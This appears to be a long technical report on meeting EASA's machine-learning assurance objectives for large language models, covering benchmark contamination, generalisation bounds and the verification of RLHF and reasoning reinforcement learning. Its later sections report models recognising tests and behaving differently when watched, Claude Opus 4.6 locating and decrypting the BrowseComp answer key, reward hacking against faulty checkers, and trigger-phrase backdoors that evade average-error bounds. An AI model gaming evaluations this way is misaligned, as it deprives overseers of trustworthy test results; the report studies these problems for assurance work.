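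Outsiders have to infer from the model's behaviour whether it was trained on the test data. Likelihood tests do this by checking the probabilities the model gives to test questions, since a model tends to give higher probabilities to text it was trained on. A single question is weak evidence, because some sentences get high probabilities even if the model wasn't trained on them. Testers therefore combine results from many questions and compare them with results from similar questions that cannot have been in the training data.

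*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister et al., 2023) proposes an ordering test that needs no comparison questions. The order of questions in a benchmark file is usually arbitrary, so a model that has never seen the file should not systematically assign the published order a higher probability than other orders. If the model rates the published order as more probable than each of 99 random shuffles, the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 100. The test gives few false alarms, but it can detect a file only if the model saw it in roughly its original order, so it would miss questions scattered across the web.

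Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tried three detection methods on 25 models. Only 201 of 335 results were correct, or 60 per cent, and each method failed differently:

- LLM Dataset Inference, a likelihood test, was right 28 times out of 32 when the comparison text closely matched the text under suspicion. On Ai2's OLMo 2 models, it wrongly reported training on two benchmarks in all six checks, possibly because the questions it used for comparison differed in difficulty or style. It also missed one medical benchmark in all seven models that had trained on it.
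- Post-Hoc Dataset Inference uses a second language model to write the comparison text. It was right 12 times out of 32 with 2,000 documents per data set, and 23 times when the second model had nearly the full data to learn from. Most benchmarks are closer to the smaller size.
- CoDeC checks whether showing the model another question from the same benchmark helps it. If the model already knows the benchmark, the example should add little. In the first group of trials, CoDeC reported training on everything, including the half of the data that the models had never seen.

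A clean result may mean only that the audit was too small. Shihab and colleagues calculate that an audit with a 5 per cent false alarm rate needs roughly (2.486 / (α × e))² questions for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a leak, where α is the fraction of the benchmark that was in the training data and e is the average difference between seen and unseen questions on the detector's score, in standard deviations. If e is 0.5, it takes about 2,500 questions to detect that 10 per cent have leaked, and about 250,000 to detect 1 per cent. At that e, an audit of a 1,000-question benchmark would miss a leak of 100 questions about half the time. These numbers are only a guide, because the formula failed in all nine cases where the researchers could test it properly at the small audit sizes it gave, and they replaced it with simulations of the actual test.

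Small leaks also distort the measured error rate less. If a random 10 per cent of the questions had leaked and the model answered them all correctly, a true error rate of 5 per cent would be measured as 4.5 per cent. The distortion could be much larger if the leaked questions were mostly hard ones, which people may well discuss online more than easy ones.

These results make EASA's allowance for low-criticality applications hard to use. An applicant who wanted to keep some common data would need to show that the ratio was below an agreed limit, which requires an upper bound on the fraction that leaked. Shihab and colleagues provide a guaranteed lower bound, and even that was too weak to be useful at realistic audit sizes. A developer with the full corpus can count exact copies, but cannot count every paraphrase with confidence. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that open records of the training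 data are still the most reliable evidence, with statistical tests as a supplement. EASA's process already requires such records.

### Two benchmark audits

Researchers can also write a new version of an old benchmark and see whether scores fall. Zhang, Da and colleagues at the data company Scale AI did this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that had been public since 2021. The team had people write about 1,200 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models, and matched them to the originals in difficulty.

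Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on new problems written to imitate GSM8K than on GSM8K itself, while the strongest models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that gave the original GSM8K text a higher probability also tended to drop further, which suggests that some had memorised it. The models tested are now old, but the method still works for any benchmark that people can imitate closely. The new problems must match the originals in difficulty, because slightly harder ones would produce the same drop as test data leaking into training.

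In February 2026, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bug reports from public software projects. The model has to change the code to fix each bug, and automatic tests check whether the bug is gone. The audit found faulty tests. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, it also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. Because the projects are public, the bug reports and their fixes were already on the web before anyone made a benchmark from them.

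The audit also found faulty tests, a problem unrelated to training data. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed, and at least 59.4 per cent had tests that rejected correct solutions. In 35.5 per cent of the 138, the tests required details of one particular solution, such as the name of a function. In another 18.8 per cent, they checked for features that the bug report never mentioned. The 59.4 per cent figure does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI had picked out the problems most likely to be faulty. Across the benchmark, at least 82 of the 500 problems, or 16.4 per cent, were faulty.

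In EASA's terms, a test that rejects a correct solution is a labelling error, like a runway corner marked in the wrong place. Engineers can correct it by rewriting the test, but the problems would still be exposed. Keeping the problems secret would have prevented the exposure but not the faulty tests.

Faulty tests lower scores, and exposure raises them. A model that remembers the original fix may pass a faulty test by using the function name the test requires, while a better programmer who has never seen the fix fails. A high score on faulty problems may therefore be a sign of exposure.

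### What it would take to meet EASA's rule

Developers and outside testers use four main remedies, often in combination.

| Remedy | Main cost | Would it meet EASA's rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Private test set | Writing and checking questions that outsiders cannot inspect | Yes, until developers use the scores to change the model |
| Questions written after the training cutoff | Continual writing | Yes, if they differ enough from older material and no later training includes them |
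| Custody by a third party | Secure access to the model, and an independent organisation to run the test | Only if the questions are also new |
| Fresh test for each release | The full cost of a new set every time | Yes, if nobody used the set during development |

Suppose a test question takes a specialist three hours to write and a colleague one hour to check, at $100 an hour. A set of 1,000 would cost $400,000, little compared with the cost of training a frontier model. A developer needs more questions to demonstrate a smaller error rate. Giving each of 30 intermediate versions its own set of 1,000 would cost $12 million and occupy about 60 people for a year. Developers could instead reuse one validation set during development and save a fresh set for the final model.

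A private test set is difficult to keep private. Testing a closed model through its developer's online service means sending the developer the questions, and their secrecy then depends on the developer's promise not to keep them or train on them. Ownership can also be a problem. In January 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, Epoch's private mathematics benchmark, and had access to most of its problems and solutions, except for a held-back set.

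Writing test questions after the cutoff rules out exact copies only if the cutoff covers all the training data. Developers often continue post-training for months after they finish collecting the pretraining corpus, so a question written in that period could still end up in the training data. Writers also reuse ideas, and an old problem with new numbers would meet the requirement that the two sets share no data points but not the requirement that they be statistically independent.

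EASA defines independence differently for assurance work, as a separation of responsibilities that makes evaluation objective. A third party provides this separation, much as Daedalean's separate group did for its landing images, but the questions it guards could have leaked years earlier. The greatest advantage of a third party is that it can control what the developer learns. If it reports only whether the model passed, the developer gets much less information for adjusting the next version than it would from a score for every question.

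The strictest reading of the rule would require combining these remedies. An outside group would write new questions, compare them with the developer's corpus, run the final model once on computers whose data the developer could not read, and retire the questions if the developer later changed the model. This is expensive but feasible, and it would be fairly straightforward for a product such as the maintenance manual search. For a general assistant, the test would be independent of the training data, but the developer would still have to show that the questions represented what users ask.

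### Models that recognise a test

Some models can tell that they are being tested, even when every question is new. Their training data contain many descriptions of AI evaluations, and test scenarios often have artificial names, tidy files or an unusually convenient opportunity to misbehave. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its test results will not represent its behaviour in operation. A runway detector has no comparable way to distinguish a test flight from an ordinary landing.

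In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts of both kinds from 61 data sets. Given one of each, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and 92 per cent for the people in the study. The researchers asked the models directly, so these figures do not show how often a model considers unprompted whether it is being tested.

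Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, wrote that it might be in a test in about 13 per cent of the transcripts from the company's automated behaviour checks. This figure probably understates how often the model recognised a test, because a model can do so without writing about it. When researchers suppressed the patterns inside the model that seemed to represent the suspicion of being tested, it misbehaved more often in some of the tests.

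The problem has already limited an outside assessment. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, describes early testing by Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models. Apollo found no serious misbehaviour, but it did not think the results were much evidence either way because the model so often mentioned that it might be in a test.

The next month, Anthropic described a case in which a model that recognised a test also undermined the independence of its questions. Anthropic had tested Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. In nine cases, the model found answers that other people had published online. In two more, it failed to find the answer by searching, suspected that the question came from a benchmark, worked out which one, then found and decrypted the answer key. Searching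 the training corpus for the questions would not have prevented this, because the model found the answers during the test.

Developers can make tests more like operation by building them from real use. They can take a recorded conversation, remove the assistant's last reply and have the new model write its own. The model then receives what a user actually wrote, without the signs of an invented scenario. This method requires users' permission. It is also harder to use for agents, because nobody can safely repeat a real payment or change to a company's database. Before training begins, developers that train on users' conversations would also have to set aside the ones they want for testing.

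## Can generalisation bounds be given for models with billions of parameters?

Researchers can now compute generalisation bounds for language models with billions of weights, but these bounds cover only the next-token prediction error of a compressed version of the model. Test-set bounds work for models of any size and can cover errors that matter for safety, but they require many independent samples, and the number rises quickly as the permitted failure rate falls.

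EASA asks the applicant in LM-04 for a quantifiable limit on the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's error in development and in operation. In LM-14, it asks the applicant to check this limit against the test set. If a runway detector misses 2 per cent of the runways in its training images and 5 per cent in flight, the gap is 3 percentage points. The applicant cannot measure the in-flight miss rate in advance, so it chooses a tolerance ε and a small probability δ, and shows that the gap is below ε with a probability above 1 − δ.

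With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the applicant claims a generalisation gap of less than one percentage point, using a method that gives a wrong answer for at most 5 per cent of the data sets the applicant could have drawn. The 95 per cent confidence level therefore reflects the chance of drawing an unrepresentative data set, such as one with hardly any difficult images, not the share of flights on which the model works.

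Researchers call a bound vacuous if even random guessing would satisfy it. LM-14 does not rule out vacuous bounds, because any test result satisfies a bound that allows an error rate of up to 130 per cent.

EASA expects LM-04, its objective on generalisation bounds, to be harder to meet with unsupervised learning. This is one reason for the Level D limit, and it might also apply to pretraining.

### Why bounds grow with the model family

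The simplest case is a single model that developers fixed before collecting the data. Its measured error is an average over n independent images, with each mistake counted as 1 and each correct answer as 0. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the probability that this average differs from the model's true error rate by ε or more to 2e^(−2nε²). For 10,000 images and a tolerance of two percentage points, the limit is about 1 in 1,500.

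Training breaks the assumption, because it uses the data to choose the model. Out of a vast number of possible networks, it picks one that does well on these particular images, and some networks do well by luck. To be safe, the bound has to hold for every network that training might have chosen. If there are M of them, the probability that at least one has a misleading score is at most M times the probability for one, or 2Me^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for the tolerance gives

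ε = √[(ln M + ln(2/δ)) / 2n]

The tolerance depends on M only through its logarithm, so choosing among a million models instead of one increases it fairly little. With 10,000 images and δ = 0.05, it rises from 1.4 to 3.0 percentage points. But a network with a million weights, each stored in 32 bits, is one of 2^32,000,000 possible networks. The applicant would need about 110 billion independent images for a tolerance of one percentage point. Each extra weight adds the same amount to ln M, so the data requirement grows in proportion to the number of weights.

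This method overcounts, because many of those networks give the same answers. In 1971, Vapnik and Chervonenkis instead counted the patterns of answers that a family of models can produce. The VC dimension, named after them, is the largest number of inputs on which the family can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. For example, a straight line can separate three suitably placed points in all eight possible ways but can never separate four points in all sixteen, so the VC dimension of straight lines in a plane is 3. A family may be able to fit any labels, even random ones, on a data set no larger than its VC dimension, so a low training error there does not prove that the model will do well on new data.

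### The VC bound for a small and a large network

In *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) studied networks built from piecewise linear units such as the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. They proved that the largest possible VC dimension of a network with W weights and L layers lies between c × WL log(W/L) and C × WL log W, where c and C are constants.

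Ignoring constants, the VC dimension is about 500,000 for a network with 10,000 weights in five layers, and of order 10^13 for one with 10^10 weights in 100 layers. The second figure is only a rough guide for language models, because they multiply parts of their input together and choose among thousands of tokens instead of answering yes or no.

For a VC dimension d, the concept paper prints the bound

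√[(d ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n]

The usual textbook form, which goes back to Vapnik, has d(ln(2n/d) + 1) + ln(4/δ) in place of the terms above n. The difference hardly matters when n is much larger than d, but otherwise the printed version fails. With half as many samples as the VC dimension, ln(2n/d) is zero and the printed bound is close to zero, although the family may be able to memorise that many examples. With still fewer samples, the formula soon requires the square root of a negative number.

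| Independent samples per unit of VC dimension | Largest gap, formula in Issue 02 | Largest gap, textbook formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | About 0 points | 141 points |
| 1 | 83 points | 130 points |
| 10 | 55 points | 63 points |
| 100 | 23 points | 25 points |
| 1,000 | 8.7 points | 9.3 points |
| 10,000 | 3.1 points | 3.3 points |

An applicant with the small network would need 500 million independent images to bring the gap below about 9 points. Recording them with Daedalean's camera would take more than two and a half years of continuous flight, and consecutive images are not independent. The large network would need 10^16 samples for the same result. The theory does work for very simple models. With a million samples, a rule with a VC dimension of 10 has a gap of at most 1.2 points.

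A network can generalise well even when its bound is loose. The VC bound has to hold for every possible distribution of inputs and for the worst network in the family, while real networks usually learn from fairly regular data and do far better than the bound guarantees. So an applicant with an excellent network may still be unable to give a useful bound under LM-04.

### Whether tokens count as samples

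For a VC dimension of 10^13, a corpus of 10 billion documents provides one sample per thousand units of VC dimension. If each token counts as a sample instead, the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek trained V3 provide about 1.5 samples per unit for the network above. The formula in Issue 02 then gives a gap of 86 points, which looks like a weak guarantee, although the textbook formula still gives an uninformative 119. For a network with a billion weights in 30 layers, the textbook formula gives an informative 45 points.

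These calculations are wrong because Hoeffding's inequality and the VC bound both need independent samples, and the tokens in a document depend heavily on one another. For example, after the first line of a famous poem, the second is nearly certain, so it adds little new evidence about the model. The token count therefore overstates the sample size. Even the number of documents may be too high, since corpora such as FineWeb contain many copies of the same page.

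*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) calls the independence assumption a "severe theoretical weakness" for language. It suggests treating each block of text that fills the model's maximum input as one sample, which is reasonable if the training software feeds these blocks to the model independently. The paper adds that the resulting theory describes how well a model compresses internet text but is too weak to describe most of the model's capabilities.

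Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) solve part of the problem in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* by treating whole documents as samples. They point out that independence depends on how researchers draw the documents, not on how different the documents are. Random draws from a collection of nearly identical pages are still independent, but the resulting bound applies only to that collection.

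### Bounds that reward compression

The VC bound treats every network in a family alike. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") allow researchers to favour some models in advance. Before seeing the data, they give each possible model h a share P(h) of a total probability of one. In the simplest version, which covers a single trained model, the gap is at most

Δ√[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

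where Δ is the range of possible losses. If all M models get equal shares, this is nearly the same as the earlier formula. If training happens to pick a model with a large share, the bound is much tighter.

Researchers usually give larger shares to models with shorter descriptions. A model that compresses to k bits gets a share of about 2^−k, so ln(1/P(h)) is about 0.69k, however many weights the model had before compression. With 10 million documents and an error between 0 and 1, the bound falls below 100 per cent only if the compressed file is smaller than about 3.6 megabytes. For a model with 124 million weights, that is less than a quarter of a bit per weight. Common compression methods leave two to four bits per weight.

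Lotfi and colleagues reached this level in 2023 with a model of 124 million weights by training only a small set of numbers. A fixed calculation turned these numbers into changes to the model's initial weights, which were random but which anyone could regenerate from a short seed. The seed and the trained numbers were therefore enough to describe the model.

The resulting bound guaranteed that the compressed model would predict the next token correctly at least 3.6 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.002 per cent for guessing. Its average loss was at most 12.12 bits per token, against 15.62 for guessing. This was the first informative bound for a language model, but the compressed model often wrote ungrammatical text. Its loss on held-out text was 10.53 bits per token, compared with 4.35 for the ordinary version of the same model. The bound for the ordinary version was 70.76 bits,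 which is uninformative because it is worse than guessing.

### Counting tokens legitimately

The next year, *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) gave a valid way to base a bound on the number of tokens. The difference between a token's loss and its expected loss given the preceding text averages zero. Azuma's inequality shows that the average of many such differences is very likely to be close to zero, even though the tokens depend on one another. The resulting bound is much like Hoeffding's, with the number of tokens in place of the number of documents.

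This allowed the team to use ordinary models with their weights rounded to two bits. On a data set of 1.2 trillion tokens, the version of Meta's LLaMA2 with 7 billion weights had a guaranteed loss of at most 4.28 bits per token, compared with 14.97 for random guessing. It would choose the wrong next token at most 47.5 per cent of the time. For the version with 70 billion weights, the limits were looser, at 6.39 bits and 58.3 per cent, because the compressed model was larger and the data set was the same.

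These bounds are much tighter partly because they cover less. They limit the average loss on new next tokens drawn after the contexts already in the data set. As the researchers state, the bounds do not cover new contexts, which include nearly every prompt that a user types. The researchers argue that a model could not do well on newly drawn tokens by memorising, since many different words can follow most pieces of text. They also estimated the bounded quantity for several GPT-2 models and found a 97.9 per cent correlation with accuracy on other tasks. The correlation is weak support, because the models came from one family and the larger ones tended to be better at everything.

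The team also found looser bounds for the chat versions of LLaMA2 than for the original models. Fine-tuning for conversation had made the chat versions more useful as assistants but worse at predicting ordinary text. An applicant who chose the model with the tightest bound would therefore choose the less useful assistant.

### Larger models and more data

Developers usually increase training data along with model size, using roughly 20 tokens per weight if they want the best result for a given amount of computation. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor et al., 2025) gives a bound suited to this case. The bound depends mainly on C, the size of the compressed model divided by the number of training tokens. Earlier bounds grew with √C, but the main term in this one grows with C, which is much smaller when C is well below 1.

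In the worked example, a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 20 training tokens per weight and three-bit weights, so C is about 0.1. The gap is then at most 1.8, in the same units as the loss, −log p with a natural logarithm. A typical training loss is about 2, so the loss is guaranteed to be at most about 3.8. This means that the geometric mean probability the model gives the correct token, about 13.5 per cent in training, could fall to about 2.2 per cent, compared with 0.002 per cent for guessing.

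The bound does not depend separately on the number of weights, so it need not become looser as models grow. DeepSeek trained V3 with about 22 tokens per weight, and the same calculation would give a similar result if V3 lost as little from three-bit weights. The team tested the bound on the Pythia models, whose training data is public. The bound improved with model size, but they left out the largest model, with 12 billion weights, because it did not compress properly.

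A more recent method needs far fewer bits. In *Requential Coding*, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) trained a "student" model on text it had generated itself. At each step, a "teacher" model trained on real data selected one of many samples from the student. Anyone with the same starting model and random seed can regenerate the samples, so a description of the student only has to record which ones the teacher selected. The record takes few bits when the two models nearly agree, regardless of the number of weights.

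With data growing in step with model size, the code needed about one bit per weight, and fewer as models grew. The resulting bounds were better than those from an idealised method that rounds weights to four bits without loss. However, the guarantee covers the student and not the teacher, so an applicant would have to deploy the student or treat it as a lossy copy of the model they wanted to use. The length of the code was also computed without producing the code itself, since finding the right samples would take impractically long for a real model.

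*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) gives a bound that depends on the number of concepts P a model draws on, out of m possible ones, instead of the model's size. The main term is √[(P ln(em/P) + ln(2/δ)) / 2N], multiplied by the range of the loss, and further terms account for what the concepts leave out. If a model used 10,000 concepts out of a million and the loss ranged from 0 to 1, reducing the main term to one percentage point would take about 280 million samples. The N samples must be independent, which again raises the problem of counting tokens as samples.

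LM-04 calls for a quantifiable bound but does not specify how tight it must be. On a literal reading, a frontier developer could use the results of Finzi and colleagues to meet it for pretraining, but would still need a bound for each later stage. For example, DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on about 800,000 examples. If these count as independent samples and the error lies between 0 and 1, a compression bound is informative only if the whole change to the model's 671 billion weights fits into about 290 kilobytes.

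### Bounds from a test set

EASA does not rule out sharper bounds of this kind in the foreseeable future. Meanwhile, it accepts bounds from the testing phase that do not depend on the model's complexity. These are much simpler, because the developers finish the model before anyone draws the test data. There is then only one model to consider, so M is 1 and the same calculation applies to the altitude alerter and to a model with a trillion weights.

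Solving Hoeffding's inequality for the number of samples gives n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²). A tolerance of one percentage point (ε = 0.01) at 95 per cent confidence (δ = 0.05) therefore requires about 18,400 independent samples. This figure holds for any error rate, but fewer samples are enough when errors are rare. If the true rate is around 5 per cent, about 1,800 samples give roughly the same precision under the usual normal approximation.

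At the $400 per question assumed earlier for specialist writing and checking, 18,400 new questions would cost about $7.4 million, which a frontier developer can afford. An applicant who gets its LM-04 bound this way should also reserve a second test set for LM-14, because a bound can't be verified with the data that produced it.

The calculation assumes that developers use the set once. If they compare 20 finished models on it, they have to divide δ by 20 and need about 33,400 samples. They need even more if they build each new model after seeing how the last one did. If they learn only whether each model passed, their 20 rounds could lead to about a million different models, so they need about 88,000 samples. If they see the exact score every time, they need about 1.4 million.

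### Rare failures

A tolerance of one percentage point is of little use for a failure that may happen only once in 100,000 trials. For rare failures, testers usually look for a long run of trials with no failures, as in the earlier example of 3,000 conversations. If the failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−pn). This probability falls to 5 per cent when pn is about 3, so the testers need about 3/p trials. The last column of the table assumes that a person takes two minutes to judge each trial.

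| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed without a failure | Time to judge them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100 hours |
| 10^-5 | 300,000 | 10,000 hours |
| 10^-7 | 30 million | 1 million hours |
| 10^-9 | 3 billion | 100 million hours |

The testing in the third row would occupy about 600 people for a year, and that in the last about 60,000. A single failure would raise the number of trials needed to claim a rate below 10^-5 from 300,000 to about 474,000. Restarting the count after each failure, without changing the model, would not be valid, because testers who kept trying would eventually get a clean run by luck.

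EASA does not currently accept learned components at Levels A and B, so the last two rows would not apply to an applicant. A rate of 10^-5 is feasible to demonstrate if a program can judge the answers, as it can for page numbers in a maintenance manual. However, aviation's limits are per flight hour, so the applicant has to convert them to rates per use. If the crew used a function ten times an hour and any wrong answer counted as a failure, 10^-5 per hour would mean 10^-6 per use, which would take three million trials to demonstrate.

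For an agent, one trial may be a task lasting several hours, with actions that depend on one another, so counting each action as a sample would repeat the mistake of counting tokens. The developer would need 300,000 separate tasks, drawn at random from those that users will give the agent, and someone would have to notice any harmful action among thousands of harmless ones.

### The distribution and the error

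Both kinds of bound apply only to inputs drawn from the same distribution as the samples. EASA treats complete and representative data as a prerequisite for deriving a bound, and Cima and colleagues recommend monitoring inputs during operation for the same reason. A general assistant has no stated input domain, so a bound derived from sampled conversations would apply only to the period they came from. If the test set had influenced training, the bound would be invalid even for that period.

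A bound on the average error does not limit attackers either, because they choose their inputs. A poisoned model that misbehaves only after a trigger phrase could satisfy every bound described here, since the phrase would almost never appear in a random sample.

The other restriction is that the bounds apply to next-token loss, which measures how well a model predicts text that people wrote, while users depend on text that the model writes. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that it may be more relevant to bound the difference in quality between the model's own text and natural text.

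A dangerous mistake can also add very little to next-token loss. Suppose one token in a leaflet of 1,000 tokens is the dose of a drug, and a model gives the right dose a probability of 0.1 and a wrong one 0.9. Its average loss over the leaflet is only 0.0022 higher than that of a model with these two probabilities swapped. The gap of 1.8 in the worked example is about 800 times larger, so the guarantee could hold for a model that got the dose wrong in every leaflet.

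Test-set bounds can cover a more relevant error, such as the share of mechanics' questions for which the program gives the wrong page of the manual, but this is still an average over all questions. If one question in 10,000 concerned an emergency repair, a random sample of 18,400 would contain about two, and the program could get both wrong without noticeably changing the measured error. The applicant would need a separate sample of emergency repair questions, which is possible only if someone has identified these repairs as important in advance.

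## How could RLHF and reasoning-focused reinforcement learning be verified?

Developers can verify most of the parts that reinforcement learning depends on, including the human preferences, the reward model and the programs that check answers. Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper has no objectives for these parts, but an applicant could give each one its own requirements and tests. This would make it less likely that training pushes a model towards the wrong goal. The applicant would still have to test the finished model thoroughly, because training can exploit unnoticed errors in the reward, and later training stages can change behaviour that has already been tested.

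### Learning from human preferences

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI described the steps of RLHF in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022). About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of roughly 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four responses yields six pairs, each with a winner and a loser.

They then trained the reward model, a language model modified to give a whole response a single score. Training reduces −log P, where P is the probability the reward model gives to the contractor's choice. If the model scores the chosen response 2 and the rejected one 1, P is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the loss would be 1.31.

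In the last step, the developers freeze the reward model and train the assistant against it. The assistant writes a response y to a prompt and receives

r(y) − β ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

Here r(y) is the reward model's score for response y, π(y) is the probability the assistant now gives to y, and π₀(y) is the probability it gave to y before this stage. The number β sets how heavily training penalises a change from the original behaviour. Training makes responses with above-average results more likely, then repeats with new responses from the changed assistant.

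If training reached the optimum, the probability of each response y would be proportional to π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β), where π₀(y) is the original assistant's probability of giving that response, r(y) is its reward, and β sets the penalty for moving away from the original assistant. Suppose the reward model overrates one odd kind of answer by 2 points, and the original assistant writes such an answer once in a million times. With β = 0.5, training multiplies its odds by e^4, or about 55, and the answer stays rare. With β = 0.1, the factor is e^20, or nearly 500 million, and the assistant would write almost nothing else. Developers stop well short of the optimum, but training still pushes in this direction. Testers who checked the reward model on the original assistant's responses would need about three million responses for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one such answer.

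### Learning from tasks with checkable answers

Reasoning-focused reinforcement learning uses a program instead of a reward model to score most tasks. In the *Nature* version of its R1 paper, DeepSeek listed about 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 coding tasks, 22,000 science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. Another 66,000 general requests had no checkable answer, so a reward model judged the responses. For agents, developers also build environments, such as a simulated computer with files and tools, where the model takes many steps before a program checks the result.

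DeepSeek had the model attempt each problem 16 times. It gave each attempt a weight equal to its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, each success gets a weight of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If only one succeeds, its weight is 3.87. The higher weight makes sense when the success is real, because a rare solution to a hard problem is worth learning from. But if a problem is too hard for the model and one attempt passes by tricking the checker, training reinforces the trick more than twice as strongly as a correct answer to a problem the model solves 4 times in 16.

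Small faults in a checker can therefore matter far more than small faults in labels. If one runway image in a thousand had a misplaced corner label, the network would still learn mostly from the other 999. But if one attempt in a thousand exploited a fault in the checker, and each round of training doubled the odds of that exploit, about half the attempts would use it after ten rounds.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from V3 with reinforcement learning alone. It used no reward models because it had found them prone to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what its developers intended.

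### Where EASA's assumptions stop holding

Daedalean could inspect its training images before training began. In reinforcement learning, developers can inspect the prompts and tasks beforehand, but the model writes most of the text it learns from during the run, and the reward influences which responses it tries. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) presents AMLAS-RL, which adapts an existing method of building safety arguments for machine learning to reinforcement learning. Its example is a wheeled vehicle that has to reach a target without a collision, and the developers build the argument iteratively.

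Developers can at least record the data after it is generated. For R1's 146,000 tasks, 16 attempts per task at 5,000 tokens each would come to about 12 billion tokens, or roughly 50 gigabytes. A hundred passes over the tasks would need only about five terabytes, much less than the FineWeb corpus. A developer could keep every attempt with its reward and the version of the model that wrote it, which would meet the spirit of the traceability requirement.

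Training curves are also less informative in reinforcement learning. For the landing system, a falling loss means the predicted corners are moving towards the marked ones. A rising reward, by contrast, may mean either that the model is improving or that it has learned to exploit a fault in the reward. EASA asks for training curves under LM-05, but a reward curve alone does not show which has happened.

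The distribution of responses also changes during training. Contractors compare responses from earlier versions of the assistant, and a reward model that was accurate on those may be wrong about the different responses the assistant writes later. Finally, reinforcement learning can amplify small random differences between runs, because a different response early in a run becomes different training data.

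Issue 02 already limits some of its requirements to supervised learning. LM-02 requires bias and variance limits only for that technique, and the reproducibility objective's full label is LM-07-SL, where SL means supervised learning. The table gives possible equivalents for the parts that reinforcement learning adds.

| Objective | Reward model | Checker or environment |
|---|---|---|
| LM-02, link between loss and performance | New human comparisons during the run | Expert inspection of successful attempts |
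| LM-07, reproducibility | Retraining on resampled preferences | Same verdicts when developers replay recorded attempts |
| LM-10, requirements-based tests | Pairs whose correct order follows from a requirement | Wrong solutions that must fail and varied correct ones that must pass |
| LM-11, stability | Different random seeds and noisy labels | Reworded tasks and repeated training runs |

### Checking that a higher reward means a better model

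Aviation has some experience of linking a reward to the performance that matters, as LM-02 requires for a loss. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes how engineers set penalties for near-collisions, alerts and changes of instruction. A program then uses a model of how aircraft move to compute a table of scores for the possible advisories in each situation. The system gives the pilot the advisory with the highest score, as do the simplified open-source versions in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026). Engineers can read the penalties, look up any score, and simulate millions of encounters to see whether the penalties produce sensible advice.

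A learned reward model has no such list, and its training labels are less certain. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time, and that the reward models were about 70 per cent accurate at predicting the choices of contractors whose labels they were not trained on. Two people marking the corners of a runway would agree much more often. A reward model may therefore be as accurate as its labels allow and still mispredict about three choices in ten.

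In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton, also at OpenAI, measured what happens when a model trains hard against such an imperfect reward. Asking people to judge every result would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, on these labels. They then optimised a language model against each small reward model and scored the results with the large one.

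The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose to a peak and then fell. The researchers described the curves with d, the square root of a standard measure of how far the language model had moved from its starting point. For reinforcement learning, the true score was close to d(α − β ln d), where α and β are constants that depend on the reward model (this β is unrelated to the penalty above). The score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance, beyond which the model is worse than before training. The researchers also tried generating n responses and keeping the one with the highest reward. For this method, d(α − βd) fitted well, and the gain disappears at twice the distance of the peak.

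Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak. Penalizing distance from the original model did not improve the best score at a given distance, so the penalty worked much like stopping earlier. The models were small by current standards, and the stand-in for human raters could not reproduce errors those raters share, such as a preference for confident answers. The numbers therefore don't carry over to a frontier model, but the shape of the curve shows why a reward curve is poor evidence for LM-02.

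An applicant could look for the peak by having people compare new responses with the original model's at regular points in the run. With 1,000 comparisons each time, the measured share of wins would be accurate to about three percentage points. The applicant could set a limit on d in the requirements before training and stop the run when the share of wins began to fall. These comparisons would act as a validation set, so the final test would need different prompts and, preferably, different raters.

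For LM-10, testers can write pairs of answers whose correct order follows from a requirement. If the assistant must not flatter users, a blunt correction should score higher than warm agreement with a mistake. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) collects such pairs for comparing reward models. Testers should also include answers that look good for the wrong reasons, such as long answers that add nothing, because training is likely to find reward model errors of this kind.

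### Stability of the reward model

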